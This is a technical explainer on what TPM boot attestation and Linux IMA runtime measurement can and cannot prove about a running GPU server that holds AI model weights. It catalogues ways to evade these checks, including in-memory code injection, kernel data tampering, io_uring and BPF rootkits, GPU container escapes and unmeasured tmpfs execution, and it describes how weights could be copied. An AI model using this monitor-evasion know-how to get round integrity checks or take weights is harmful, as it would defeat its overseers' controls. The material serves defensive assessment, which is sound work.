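# What boot-time attestation cannot show about a running server node

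## What a boot attestation states and what it leaves open

Boot attestation lets another machine check which software a server loaded when it started. During start-up, the server uses a security chip to record a cryptographic hash of each piece of software. The other machine, called the verifier, later requests a signed copy of those records from the chip and compares them with approved values. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, a documentation page for an open-source verifier, lists some uses for the result: raising an alert about an unauthorised change, deciding whether to accept a workload, and releasing the keys to an encrypted data store. On a server that runs a large AI model, that store may hold the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model.

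The records cover start-up, but servers run for days or weeks afterwards. In that time, an attacker can take over a program or the operating system without changing anything the records describe. Engineers use the term "runtime gap" for the difference between what the server measured at load time and what it is doing now. The gap exists even when every part of the attestation works as designed.

### From power-on to user programs

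A Linux server starts in stages. Firmware stored in a flash chip on the motherboard runs first and sets up the hardware. On current servers, it follows the UEFI standard. The firmware loads a bootloader, a small program (often GRUB) that finds and loads the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It manages memory and devices and controls what every other program may do. It then starts the user programs: system services, login shells and, on an AI server, the process that serves the model.

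A program running as root, the Linux administrator account, can read nearly every file and change most settings, but it is still a user program. The processor runs it in a restricted mode, and it has to go through the kernel to reach files, devices and other processes. An operator can configure the kernel to deny some of root's requests. Kernel code runs with full privilege, and no user program can deny it access to anything.

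Secure boot checks the signature on each start-up component and refuses to run one that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot records each component's hash, then runs the component regardless and leaves the judgement to a remote verifier.

A server can both measure its software at start-up and enforce a policy on what may run. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) chose measurement, which they call trusted boot, because each remote party has its own standard for an acceptable system and one machine cannot enforce all of those standards at start-up.

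### How the TPM accumulates measurements

A hash function H turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, a changed input gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct an input that produces a chosen hash. A measurement is the hash of a component, taken before that component runs.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or a firmware function that the hardware isolates from the operating system, stores the measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a typical TPM has 24 PCRs, with 0 to 7 for the firmware and 8 to 15 for the operating system. The registry also lists PCR 9 as the one where GRUB records every file it reads, and PCR 10 as the one that protects the IMA measurement list, the kernel's log of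 files used since boot.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)
```

Here m is the new measurement and || means joining two strings end to end. Real machines spread the boot measurements over several PCRs, but one register is enough to show the arithmetic. After a restart it holds zeros. Let m1, m2 and m3 be the hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel:

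```
P1 = H(0  || m1)      after the firmware
P2 = H(P1 || m2)      after the bootloader
P3 = H(P2 || m3)      after the kernel
   = H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3)
```

The final value depends on all three measurements and on their order. The server also keeps an event log, an ordinary list of the individual measurements, because P3 alone doesn't reveal them.

Suppose someone has replaced the bootloader, so that its hash is m2\* instead of m2. The firmware hashes the replacement before running it, so the register ends at P3\* instead of P3. As Sailer and colleagues point out, a malicious component that has gained control is too late to hide its own hash, which is already in the register. To restore P3, the attacker could only use another extend, and would have to find an x for which H(P3\* || x) = P3. With SHA-256, that search takes on the order of 2^256 attempts. The attacker can easily edit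 the event log, but the edited log would no longer reproduce the value in the TPM.

A restart does clear the register. But then the firmware runs first again and measures whatever is on the disk, including the replaced bootloader if it is still there. (There is a variant, the dynamic root of trust, in which the processor starts a new chain of measurements without a reboot. The discussion here concerns the ordinary, static kind.)

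### How a verifier requests and checks a quote

A quote is a statement of PCR values, signed by the TPM, that includes a fresh number from the verifier. The exchange that Sailer and colleagues set out in 2004 used the older SHA-1 hash and 160-bit nonces, but its steps are still the ones in use:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict, and sends it to the server.
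2. A program on the server, the agent, passes the nonce to the TPM and names the PCRs to report.
3. The TPM signs the PCR values together with the nonce, using an attestation key whose private half never leaves the TPM unprotected.
4. The agent fetches the event log and sends it back along with the quote.
5. The verifier checks the certificate for the attestation key, then the signature, then that the nonce is the one it sent.
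6. The verifier replays the log: it starts from zero, repeats every extend in order, and compares the result with the signed PCR values.
7. If they match, the verifier compares each log entry with its reference values, the hashes of firmware, bootloaders and kernels that the operator accepts.

The certificate guards against one server passing off another's quote as its own. Steps 3 and 6 expose a doctored log. The nonce stops the server from replaying a quote it obtained before a compromise. It has to be unpredictable, because a server that could guess future nonces could have the TPM sign quotes for them in advance.

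None of this requires trusting the agent, which could refuse to answer but cannot forge a quote, even with root access. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), part of the TPM 2.0 specification, explains why. Messages that the TPM builds from its own internal state begin with a fixed marker value, and an attestation key will not sign outside data that starts with that marker. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version, 185, of March 2026, as current.

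### Booted on Monday, quoted on Thursday

If a server node boots at 09:00 on Monday and a verifier requests a quote every 300 seconds, the node will have answered 864 requests by 09:00 on Thursday. Each request has a new nonce and each quote has a new signature, but the boot measurements in every quote are the same ones recorded while the node was booting on Monday.

So the nonce proves that the TPM signed on Thursday, but not when the firmware and bootloader took the hashes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general attestation framework from the internet standards body IETF, states that a matching nonce shows the signing happened after the verifier created the nonce, but does not show how long before its collection a claim was created. The values may be much older than the signature, and the framework makes the signer responsible for ensuring that they still hold.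 A TPM cannot do this for a boot measurement, because it receives hashes through a narrow command interface and cannot inspect the host's memory to check whether Monday's kernel is still intact.

The draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) defines fresh evidence as evidence that contains the current nonce, and warns that this requires a new signature but not new measurements. For example, the hash of a second-stage bootloader normally changes when someone updates the bootloader, not when a verifier requests new evidence.

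In Keylime's terminology, the measuring environment collects the measurements and the certifying environment certifies that it received them. For boot attestation, the measuring environment is the firmware and bootloader on their hardware, and the certifying environment is the TPM. On the example node, the measuring environment finished measuring on Monday, and only the certifying environment is still active on Thursday.

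More frequent quotes therefore don't narrow the gap for boot measurements. A verifier that asked every second instead of every 300 seconds would collect more signatures over the same hashes. The interval matters for evidence that grows while the node runs, such as the IMA measurement list, but the IETF concedes that a race is always possible even then, since the node's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 papers by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, distinguishes continuous monitoring from snapshots and notes that malware can evade snapshots by altering the system between checks. Malware doesn't need that timing to evade boot quotes and can stay resident through all 864 checks, because none of them depends on the running state.

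A verifier can detect a restart by comparing repeated quotes. Sailer and colleagues describe a machine that passes one check, is compromised and does damage, then reboots into a clean state and passes the next check with the same measurements as before. They propose recording a counter that only goes up, so that measurement lists from before and after a reboot differ. TPM 2.0 has its own reset counter, which a quote includes in the signed data. A verifier that finds the same count on Monday and Thursday can conclude that the node has been up throughout. This rules out a reboot to hide a compromise, but an attacker who wants to stay on the running node has no reason to reboot it.

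### What the verifier takes on trust

Even the statement about Monday rests on assumptions that the quote cannot confirm.

The measuring code has to record true hashes. Each stage measures the next, so nothing has measured the first one. The Trusted Computing Group calls such elements roots of trust and says they "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A certificate can describe how a manufacturer built one, but no outside test can show that it is working correctly. Keylime stresses that nothing in the TPM ties a log entry to a real event either. In its example, the chain of trust goes back to the baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that loads the firmware. The TPM also does not check who sends it a measurement, so other software on the node can append entries. This gains an attacker little in the boot log, because boot events logged after the boot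 sequence ends make no sense.

The TPM also has to be genuine and has to be the one in this node. The manufacturer's certificate for a TPM's endorsement key, its built-in identity, shows that the chip is genuine but contains nothing about the machine around it. Without a further link between the two, a compromised node could forward the verifier's nonce to a clean machine and return that machine's quote. The Trusted Computing Group provides for a platform certificate, in which an outside party vouches for the physical connection between TPM and server. Keylime does not verify a node's identity by default. It leaves the operator to check the endorsement key by hand, keep an inventory of which key belongs to which machine, or use manufacturer-issued device certificates that contain a serial number. This step seems easy to skip because quotes still verify without it.

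The reference values have to be right, too. A matching hash identifies the kernel but doesn't show whether that kernel has a known vulnerability. Keylime describes an attacker who swaps in an old, vulnerable bootloader. Secure boot accepts it because the vendor's signature is still valid, and revoking the vendor's key would stop many other machines from booting. A verifier catches the swap if its list contains only current bootloaders, but misses it if nobody has pruned the list since the last security fix. The operator also has to produce some entries. For example, Linux distributions typically build the initrd, the temporary file system that the kernel uses early in start-up, separately on each machine, so there is no vendor hash to compare it with.

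Sailer and colleagues also state the assumption that the measurement of a piece of code is enough to describe its behaviour. The runtime gap follows directly from this assumption, because a kernel with an exploitable bug has the same hash before and after somebody exploits it. For the kernel, the assumption means that code changes only when someone loads or unloads a module, an add-on piece of kernel code. They explicitly set aside the case in which a device overwrites kernel code in memory.

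### Attacker positions and the places where weights sit

How much the gap matters depends on where the attacker stands. Four positions are enough for a node like this one.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What remains outside that control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprivileged code | One or more processes under an ordinary account, for example a model server that a malicious request has hijacked | Other accounts' private files, root, the kernel |
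| Root | Every user program, nearly every file, most settings | The kernel, to the extent that its configuration refuses root's requests |
| Kernel | Host memory, device drivers, and every answer that a program gets from the operating system | The TPM's stored values and private keys |
| Firmware or physical access | Code that runs before or beneath the kernel, or the hardware itself | Possibly nothing that the verifier relies on, since the measuring code may be false |

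An attacker often moves down this table, starting with a flaw in a network service and working towards the kernel. An attacker with root or kernel control cannot rewrite the boot PCRs, but doesn't need to, because the verifier still accepts the values from Monday. Firmware and physical access differ because they threaten the measurements themselves. Sailer and colleagues exclude direct hardware attacks from their threat model on the grounds that a TPM cannot prevent them.

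The weights are in several places at once. One copy is on disk, either on the node or on network storage. When the model server loads it, the contents pass through host memory, and Linux usually keeps some of them in its page cache, which holds file contents in memory. The working copy is in GPU memory, with 125 GB on each GPU if 1 TB of weights is spread evenly over eight. Network buffers hold pieces of the weights whenever the node fetches them from storage or sends them to another node.

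Disk encryption protects only the first of these copies, and mainly against theft of the drive, because a running node has the key. An attacker with root can read the file or the memory of the process that has loaded it. Kernel code can read host memory and network buffers directly, and it can reach GPU memory through the driver unless the GPUs run in a confidential-computing mode that shuts the host out. The model server usually runs under an ordinary account and must be able to read the weights, so an attacker who hijacks that process can copy them without becoming root. Copying a file does not change its hash, and the boot measurements were complete before the node loaded any weights, so a later quote would be the same whether or not someone had copied them.

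## Listing the compromises that leave boot measurements unchanged

None of the compromises in this table requires sending the TPM another extend command, so the boot measurements should be the same before and after each one.

| Compromise | What changes in memory | Position it needs | Position it gives | Why the boot PCRs stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injected into a running process | Instructions, function addresses or threads inside the process | Control of that process, or root | The rights of that process | The boot chain never measured the process |
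| Kernel memory corruption | Whatever part of kernel memory the bug exposes | Usually unprivileged code, sometimes only network access | Root, and often the kernel | The bootloader hashed the kernel before anyone triggered the bug |
| Changes to kernel data only | Values such as a process's user ID, while kernel code stays intact | A way to write to kernel memory | Root, or concealment | The values did not exist when the bootloader hashed the kernel |
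| Malicious BPF programs and other rootkits | Extra code in the kernel or in user programs | Usually root | Concealment and lasting access | The attacker loads the code after boot |
| Container escape | Often only a new process on the host | Code in a container, or control of its image | Usually root on the host | Container software starts after the boot measurements end |
| Stolen credentials | Nothing unusual | A valid password, key or token | Whatever the account may do | All the software is unmodified |

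### Code inside a running process

Linux starts a program by mapping its file into memory. Pendergrass, Hull and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Report*, a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Security Agency, describe several ways to alter the process afterwards. An attacker can overwrite its instructions, redirect the addresses through which it calls library functions, or start an extra thread. The added code often sits in anonymous memory, which has no file behind it, and it runs with all the permissions of the process, including a model server's access to the weights. (An unsafe model file is one way to get such code running in the first place.)

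They also describe a 2013 intrusion, known as Evanescent Bat, in which attackers compromised many Linux servers at a large European IT company. The implant existed only in memory, and nobody noticed it until its operators revealed themselves by mistake.

Writing code straight into memory changes neither the boot PCRs nor PCR 10. Injecting a shared library normally leaves more of a trace because it requires a file. IMA can hash that file as the kernel maps it, which changes PCR 10 but not the boot PCRs.

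Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, a paper of September 2026, tested this difference. Their system admits a Linux PC to an online game only if its TPM quote and IMA measurement list pass a check. They ran six attacks against a demonstration game on one desktop, which had Ubuntu 22.04 and a firmware TPM. The system caught four of them:

- a replaced program file, after 15.0 seconds
- an edited IMA measurement list, after 15.1 seconds
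- an old attestation report sent again, after 0.1 seconds
- a virtual machine with a software TPM, after 15.3 seconds

It missed the other two attacks, one that used a debugger to write into the game's memory and one that ran code from anonymous memory. Gedela and Yaswanth had predicted all six results.

A first attestation averaged 15.0 seconds. Reading and hashing a log of about 8,000 entries took 12.2 of those seconds. On a node with a 300-second attestation interval, a replaced program could run for nearly five minutes before the next check began.

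The people who built the system ran this small test themselves, and they did not try commercial cheating tools. They also report a 100% detection rate over 500 scripted sessions, but all of these involved a file, a log, a replayed report or a fake TPM, so the figure doesn't cover memory attacks. The two missed attacks are more convincing evidence than the four detected ones, because a single success shows that a bypass exists. The reason it worked applies to any machine with IMA, which hashes files and does not measure memory that has no file behind it.

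A tool that inspects process memory can find some of these compromises. Pendergrass and colleagues built one that compares executable memory with the files on disk and flags executable anonymous memory. It produced evidence of all six techniques they tried, but they used simple samples, switched off several of Linux's built-in defences and checked some results by hand.

It would fit a GPU node badly as it stands. By default it inspects only the memory of root's processes, and a model server usually runs under another account. It also needs exceptions for interpreters such as Python, which legitimately create executable anonymous memory. Collecting the data took 199 seconds on an idle virtual machine and 606 seconds on a busy one, so one pass could take longer than the interval between two quotes.

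### Inside the kernel

A memory corruption bug lets a program write to kernel memory that it should not be able to reach. For example, if the kernel keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, an attacker may be able to fill that memory with chosen contents. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University turned an ordinary user into root through "Bad Epoll" (CVE-2026-46242), a flaw in the kernel's facility for waiting on many files or connections at once. A patch is available.

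An attacker can compromise a running kernel by changing only its data. The kernel records the user ID under which each process runs, and root's ID is zero. Overwriting a process's ID with zero makes it run as root. The kernel's code still matches what the bootloader hashed at boot, so even a fresh hash of that code in memory would not reveal the change. Other changes to data can remove a process from the lists that administrators see or switch off a security check.

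A rootkit is software that hides an intruder and preserves access. On Linux, the traditional kind is a kernel module that root loads. A rootkit can also use BPF, a facility for loading small programs into the running kernel, mostly for monitoring and networking. The kernel checks that a BPF program is safe to run, but not what it is for. A malicious one can watch programs' system calls to the kernel, copy data that passes through them and, in some configurations, change the results. IMA can log a kernel module's file, but a BPF program is harder to log because its loader passes it to the kernel from memory.

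Some rootkits run entirely outside the kernel. *io_uring Is Back, This Time as a Rootkit* (Schendel, 2025) presents Curing, a demonstration by the security company ARMO. Curing is an ordinary program that uses io_uring, a kernel interface available since Linux 5.1, to place requests in memory it shares with the kernel instead of making a system call for each one. At the time, io_uring supported 61 operations, including file and network access.

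Many monitoring tools watch system calls, and an operator might rely on them to detect compromises in the days after boot. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, missed Curing completely, and its maintainers said they were working on a plugin. Tetragon, another open-source tool, can detect Curing if the operator configures it to watch deeper points in the kernel. Microsoft Defender missed most of the test actions whether or not they went through io_uring, so its result is weak evidence about io_uring in particular. Schendel recommends attaching monitors to the kernel's own security checks, which io_uring requests also pass through. ARMO sells a competing product, but it has published Curing so that others can repeat the test.

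An attacker who controls the kernel can also corrupt the evidence gathered after boot by patching IMA in memory or falsifying its entries, as Gedela and Yaswanth point out. Hashes already in PCR 10 stay there, but the altered kernel can stop adding new ones or record an approved hash for a malicious file, and the quote would still verify.

Current designs tend to exclude this case by assumption. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a protocol for applications that use an enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the operating system. Whenever the enclave requests evidence, a trusted background program hashes the running application's code. This goes further than boot attestation, but the paper assumes that an attacker cannot modify the Linux kernel after boot, and it places exploits against the firmware, bootloader, kernel and measuring program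 out of scope. Its formal proofs cover replayed, altered, forged and relayed messages, but they depend on the kernel assumption, which a flaw like Bad Epoll can break.

Pendergrass and colleagues also assume an intact kernel for their toolkit. But they concede that on existing systems, most attackers who can modify arbitrary processes could probably also modify the kernel or the measuring tools. To address this, they propose measuring the kernel separately.

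### Container escapes on GPU servers

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, which restricts their view of files and other resources. On GPU servers, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs. Parts of it run with high privileges on the host while handling files from the container image. Researchers at the security company Wiz found two serious flaws in the toolkit.

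| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected toolkit | 1.16.1 and earlier | 1.17.7 and earlier |
| Affected GPU Operator (installs the toolkit on clusters) | 24.6.1 and earlier | 25.3.0 and earlier |
| Effect | A crafted image gains access to the host's files | A container's owner can run code as root on the host |
| Complete fix | Toolkit 1.17.4 | Toolkit 1.17.8, GPU Operator 25.3.1 |

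NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024) classifies the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the default configuration. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists the affected versions of the GPU Operator. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and the company fixed the rest under CVE-2025-23359. In Wiz's demonstration, the container first gained read-only access to the host's files, which would be enough for an attacker to copy weights from the disk. The researchers then took over the host. They found several cloud providers exposed, and in some cases they could have compromised a whole cluster shared by several customers.

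The second flaw was in a hook, a set-up step that the toolkit runs on the host when a container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warns that a customer on shared GPU hardware could exploit the flaw to steal the models of every other customer on the same machine. NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists disabling the hook as a workaround.

The Container Device Interface, an alternative way to give containers access to devices, avoided the first flaw, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 it was the only mode exposed to the second.

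The toolkit is ordinary software on the node's disk, and its version does not affect the boot PCRs. A verifier that receives only boot measurements therefore cannot tell a node with the vulnerable 1.17.7 from one with the fixed 1.17.8, let alone detect an escape.

Wiz advises operators not to rely on containers alone and to add a stronger barrier such as virtual machines, which fail less often but do fail. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, a page on a small administration site, describes a November 2026 flaw in KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines. On AMD hosts that let virtual machines run other virtual machines, root inside a guest could read and write the host's memory. Researchers read about 127 GB from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, equal in size to roughly an eighth of the example node's 1 TB of weights. The fix is in stable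 kernels 7.3.5, 6.18.64 and 6.12.118.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker with an administrator's login key or a service's access token doesn't need an exploit. The node accepts the login, starts a normal session and opens the files the account may read. If the attacker copies the weights with an already installed tool, the IMA measurement list gains at most one more approved hash. If the token also opens the network storage where the weights are kept, the attacker can copy them from there without accessing the node.

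No measurement of software, at boot or later, can detect this, because the software is doing what its owners intended. The traces are in login records, storage access logs and the volume of outgoing traffic.

### How often an ordinary account can become root

The kernel project assigns its own CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. According to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, the project rose from third-largest issuer in 2024 to largest in 2025. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports an average of about 500 fixed CVEs per version in the 6.x series, which includes every version released in 2025. The number per version passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and was close to 2,000 by 1 September 2026. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) reports 2,308 kernel CVEs for the first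 half of 2026.

These totals include many bugs that cannot be used to gain root access. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who published the half-year figures, sees them as a sign of responsible reporting rather than poor security.

A count of working exploits is more useful to an assessor. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) listed nine vulnerabilities by July, all with public exploit code and an available patch. The university marked two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. The tracker includes only flaws the university chose to follow, so the true number may be higher.

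Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in most Linux distributions released since 2017, lets an ordinary user overwrite cached copies of files. Operators may have to act quickly on such flaws. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) dates the kernel patch to 1 April and the public disclosure to 29 April, with a working exploit online within 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as exploited by 1 May.

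Sometimes an exploit is published before the flaw is fixed. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes six flaws that became public in October, including one with a working root exploit and no merged fix.

The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it exploited a flaw in the kernel's TCP code to run commands as root on servers using Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several network paths. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fix when the article was published.

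Given this record, an assessor should assume that code running under an ordinary account is likely to gain root access on any node whose kernel is behind on patches. The example node keeps Monday's kernel until it restarts, unless the operator patches the kernel while it runs. Boot attestation helps the operator find every node that still needs a restart, once the vulnerable kernel is removed from the reference values.

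### What a reboot clears

A full restart discards injected code, altered kernel data, BPF programs and any rootkit that exists only in memory. Linux can also use kexec to switch to a new kernel without going back through the firmware. That does not reset the TPM, so the boot PCRs would still hold the measurements of the previous kernel while a different one is running.

Changes on disk survive a restart. A scheduled job or an extra login key can let the intruder back in within minutes, and the boot PCRs don't cover such files. They do cover some changes to early start-up. Pendergrass and colleagues describe Horse Pill, a rootkit that installs its own initrd. The next boot would record a different hash for the initrd, and a verifier with a reference value for that node's initrd would notice the change. Implants in the BMC or in the firmware of other devices can also survive a restart.

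A restart leaves the original flaw in place unless the node boots patched software. Stolen credentials work until someone revokes them, and restarting does not recover weights that have already left the node.

A reboot also erases the contents of memory and the IMA measurement list, so an operator who suspects an intrusion should save both as evidence before restarting the node.

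## Collecting and checking the list of files a node has used

The boot PCRs stop changing once the kernel is running, but PCR 10 can keep changing while the node is up. Linux extends it through the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files when programs first use them and keeps the results in an ordered list. A verifier that receives this list with every quote can notice that someone started an unknown program after boot, which boot measurements cannot show.

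*IMA and EVM Concepts*, in the IMA documentation, describes three functions of IMA. Measurement only keeps a record. IMA can also appraise files, blocking those with a wrong hash or signature, and copy file hashes into the node's audit log.

### From a policy to a checked list

1. The operator writes an IMA policy, a set of rules for which file uses the kernel should measure, and the node loads it during start-up.
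2. When a program uses a file, the kernel looks for a rule that matches.
3. If a measurement rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
4. Unless it has already recorded this file, the kernel appends an entry to the list and extends PCR 10.
5. The agent answers each request from the verifier with the list and a quote that covers PCR 10.
6. The verifier checks the quote and replays the list, as it does with the boot log.
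7. The verifier looks up each entry in an allowlist of approved files.

The kernel finishes steps 3 and 4 before a new program executes its first instruction. A malicious program therefore cannot keep itself off the list, for the same reason that a malicious bootloader cannot hide its hash.

Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a set-up guide, includes a demonstration policy. Six of its rules are enough to show how one works:

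| Rule | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994` | Skips tmpfs, a filesystem that exists only in memory |
| `dont_measure fsmagic=0x794c7630` | Skips overlayfs, the layered filesystem that containers commonly use |
| `dont_measure obj_type=var_log_t` | Skips files with the label for logs in SELinux, a Linux access-control system |
| `measure func=BPRM_CHECK` | Hashes each program that the kernel starts |
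| `measure func=FILE_MMAP mask=MAY_EXEC` | Hashes each file that a program maps into memory as executable, mostly shared libraries |
| `measure func=MODULE_CHECK uid=0` | Hashes each kernel module that root loads |

The kernel uses the first rule that matches, so the exclusions come before the measurement rules. This policy covers executable code but leaves out most data, so an extra login key, a changed configuration file or the model weights would not appear in the list.

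### Reading and replaying five entries

The same guide prints the start of a list from a running machine. With the hashes shortened, it looks like this:

```
PCR  template hash  format  file hash         path
10   3c93cea3...    ima-ng  sha1:ac7dd11b...  boot_aggregate
10   3d1452eb...    ima-ng  sha1:a212d835...  /usr/lib/systemd/systemd
10   e213099a...    ima-ng  sha1:6da34b1b...  /usr/lib64/ld-2.28.so
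10   7efd8e2a...    ima-ng  sha1:af78ea0b...  /usr/lib/systemd/libsystemd-shared-239.so
10   784fbf69...    ima-ng  sha1:b0c601bf...  /etc/ld.so.cache
```

In the `ima-ng` format, an entry contains a file hash and a path. The template hash is a hash over both, and the kernel extends PCR 10 with it. (For a SHA-256 register, recent kernels compute the same hash with SHA-256, although the usual list file prints the SHA-1 version.)

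The first entry, `boot_aggregate`, is a hash of PCR values rather than of a file. The IMA documentation gives the range as PCRs 0 to 9, but some papers give a different one, so an engineer who writes a verifier should check which PCRs the kernel on the node includes. The entry ties the list to one particular boot. If someone had replaced the bootloader, `boot_aggregate` would differ from the expected value, and a verifier could notice even from a quote that covered only PCR 10.

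The next three entries are systemd, the first regular user program on most Linux systems; the loader that connects programs to their libraries; and one of systemd's own libraries. The fifth is a data file the loader uses to find libraries. The demonstration policy would normally skip this file, which suggests that the list came from a machine with a broader policy that also measured files read by root.

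To replay the list, the verifier calls the five template hashes t1 to t5 and repeats the kernel's arithmetic:

```
Q1 = H(0  || t1)
Q2 = H(Q1 || t2)
Q3 = H(Q2 || t3)
Q4 = H(Q3 || t4)
Q5 = H(Q4 || t5)
```

Q5, the result of replaying the list, has to equal the signed value of PCR 10. The verifier also has to recompute every template hash from the file hash and path next to it. Otherwise, an attacker could change a path, leave the template hash alone and still pass the replay.

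The list may grow between when the TPM signs and when the agent reads the list. The verifier can allow for this by stopping at the entry where its running value equals the signed one and leaving any later entries for the next quote.

The nonce matters more here than for boot measurements, because replaying an old quote and list would hide every program that has started since. OSV's *GHSA q8w6 w55c ccv5* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Keylime 7.14.0 and 7.14.1 used a hard-coded nonce, which allowed replays. Version 7.14.2 fixed the problem.

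### The allowlist and a real alarm

Keylime calls its allowlist a runtime policy. This policy is on the verifier and controls what the verifier accepts. It is separate from the IMA policy, which is on the node and controls what the kernel records. The runtime policy maps each path to one or more approved hashes and can also contain patterns for paths that the verifier should ignore.

One of Keylime's scripts builds such a policy from the files on a running machine, and another converts an existing measurement list into one. Both produce a sound policy only if the machine has not been compromised. If an intruder has already replaced a program there, the replacement's hash goes onto the allowlist and passes every later check. Keylime advises operators to build the policy in a secure environment, ideally on a computer that never connects to the internet.

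The guide suggests a simple test, which is to run a script as root that the policy does not include. The verifier then prints a warning that it did not find `/root/evil_script.sh` in the allowlist, followed by a count:

```
template-hash 0 fnf 1 hash 0 good 781
```

Here 781 entries passed. One had a path missing from the allowlist ("fnf" stands for "file not found"). No entry had a known path with an unapproved hash, and no template hash was inconsistent with its entry. The verifier marks the node as failed and stops requesting quotes from it.

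In a second test, the tester runs a signed program, adds one byte to the file, and runs it again. The list then contains two entries with the same path and different hashes, and the verifier reports one bad signature among 3,042 good entries.

Deleting the file does not clear either alarm, because its entry remains in the list and the verifier needs that entry to reproduce PCR 10. Keylime's instructions for an invalid signature are to reboot the node so that it starts a clean list.

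A verifier can trigger a response as well as a warning. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) used Keylime on rented physical servers whose network links were encrypted. Keylime detected a violation from the list and quote in less than one second, then revoked the server's network key. The other servers had dropped their connections to that server about three seconds after the process began.

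These times appear to cover the check and the response but not the wait for the next quote, which can last almost 300 seconds on the example node. Sending 1 TB in that time requires about 27 gigabits per second, which a server with a 100-gigabit network card could manage. With quotes this far apart, the list can help an operator establish that an intruder ran a program, but the operator cannot rely on it to stop the copying.

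### What a matching list proves

When the replay succeeds and every entry is approved, the verifier has evidence about the node that the boot PCRs could not provide. For example, the kernel hashes the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's programs when they start, so a verifier with the right reference values can distinguish a node that has run the vulnerable version 1.17.7 from one that has run only the fixed version 1.17.8.

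Entries from before a kernel compromise also survive it. If an intruder starts an exploit program from the node's disk and controls the kernel one second later, the program's template hash is already in PCR 10. The replay fails if the intruder sends a list without that entry, and refusing to answer leaves the verifier without a quote, which should also raise an alarm.

The same intruder could avoid creating the entry by running the exploit from memory or from an excluded filesystem. Once the kernel is compromised, the intruder can suppress new entries, so their absence means nothing. The list is therefore good evidence of which files were used while the kernel was intact, but it cannot show when the kernel was compromised.

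As with the boot log, any program with access to the TPM can add entries for files the node never used, and an attacker can put a matching line in the list before sending it. For example, if the operator requires a security monitor on every node and looks for its hash in the list, root could add that entry without ever starting the monitor. An attacker gains nothing by adding an entry for malware, so an unapproved entry is stronger evidence that something went wrong than an approved entry is that a program ran.

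An operator can reduce this problem by restricting access to the TPM. Sasaki and colleagues' protocol for applications with enclaves uses SELinux to let only the measuring program use the TPM functions the protocol needs, and the SELinux policy is itself measured at boot. A similar rule could limit which programs may extend PCR 10, as long as the kernel that enforces it is intact.

The entries in the example contain no time, user or process number, so the verifier can tell only that a new entry was added between two quotes. IMA's audit function records the missing details, and the IMA documentation shows an audit record with the user, the process and the command that triggered it. These records are in an ordinary file on the node, where root can edit them, so the operator should copy them to another machine as they appear.

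### File uses that add no entry

Some uses escape the list because IMA works on files and hashes them only at first access. The documentation puts later changes to memory outside its threat model, including changes to a file that a program has already mapped. This is why Gedela and Yaswanth's debugger test passed unnoticed. (A file that changes while a program has it open causes a separate problem, which IMA can flag as a violation.)

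The list also omits files on excluded filesystems. The kernel generates the contents of some of these, such as the one that reports process information, so excluding them adds little risk. A tmpfs filesystem starts empty, but programs can then put anything in it. Operators exclude it because nobody can list the hashes of temporary files in advance. On many Linux systems, ordinary accounts can write to at least one tmpfs directory, and a program they start from there leaves no entry in the list under the demonstration policy.

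In February 2025, Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), asked about two less obvious gaps on linux-integrity, the mailing list for developers of this part of the kernel. His group had found them while testing IMA with Keylime. Both come from the way IMA avoids repeating measurements.

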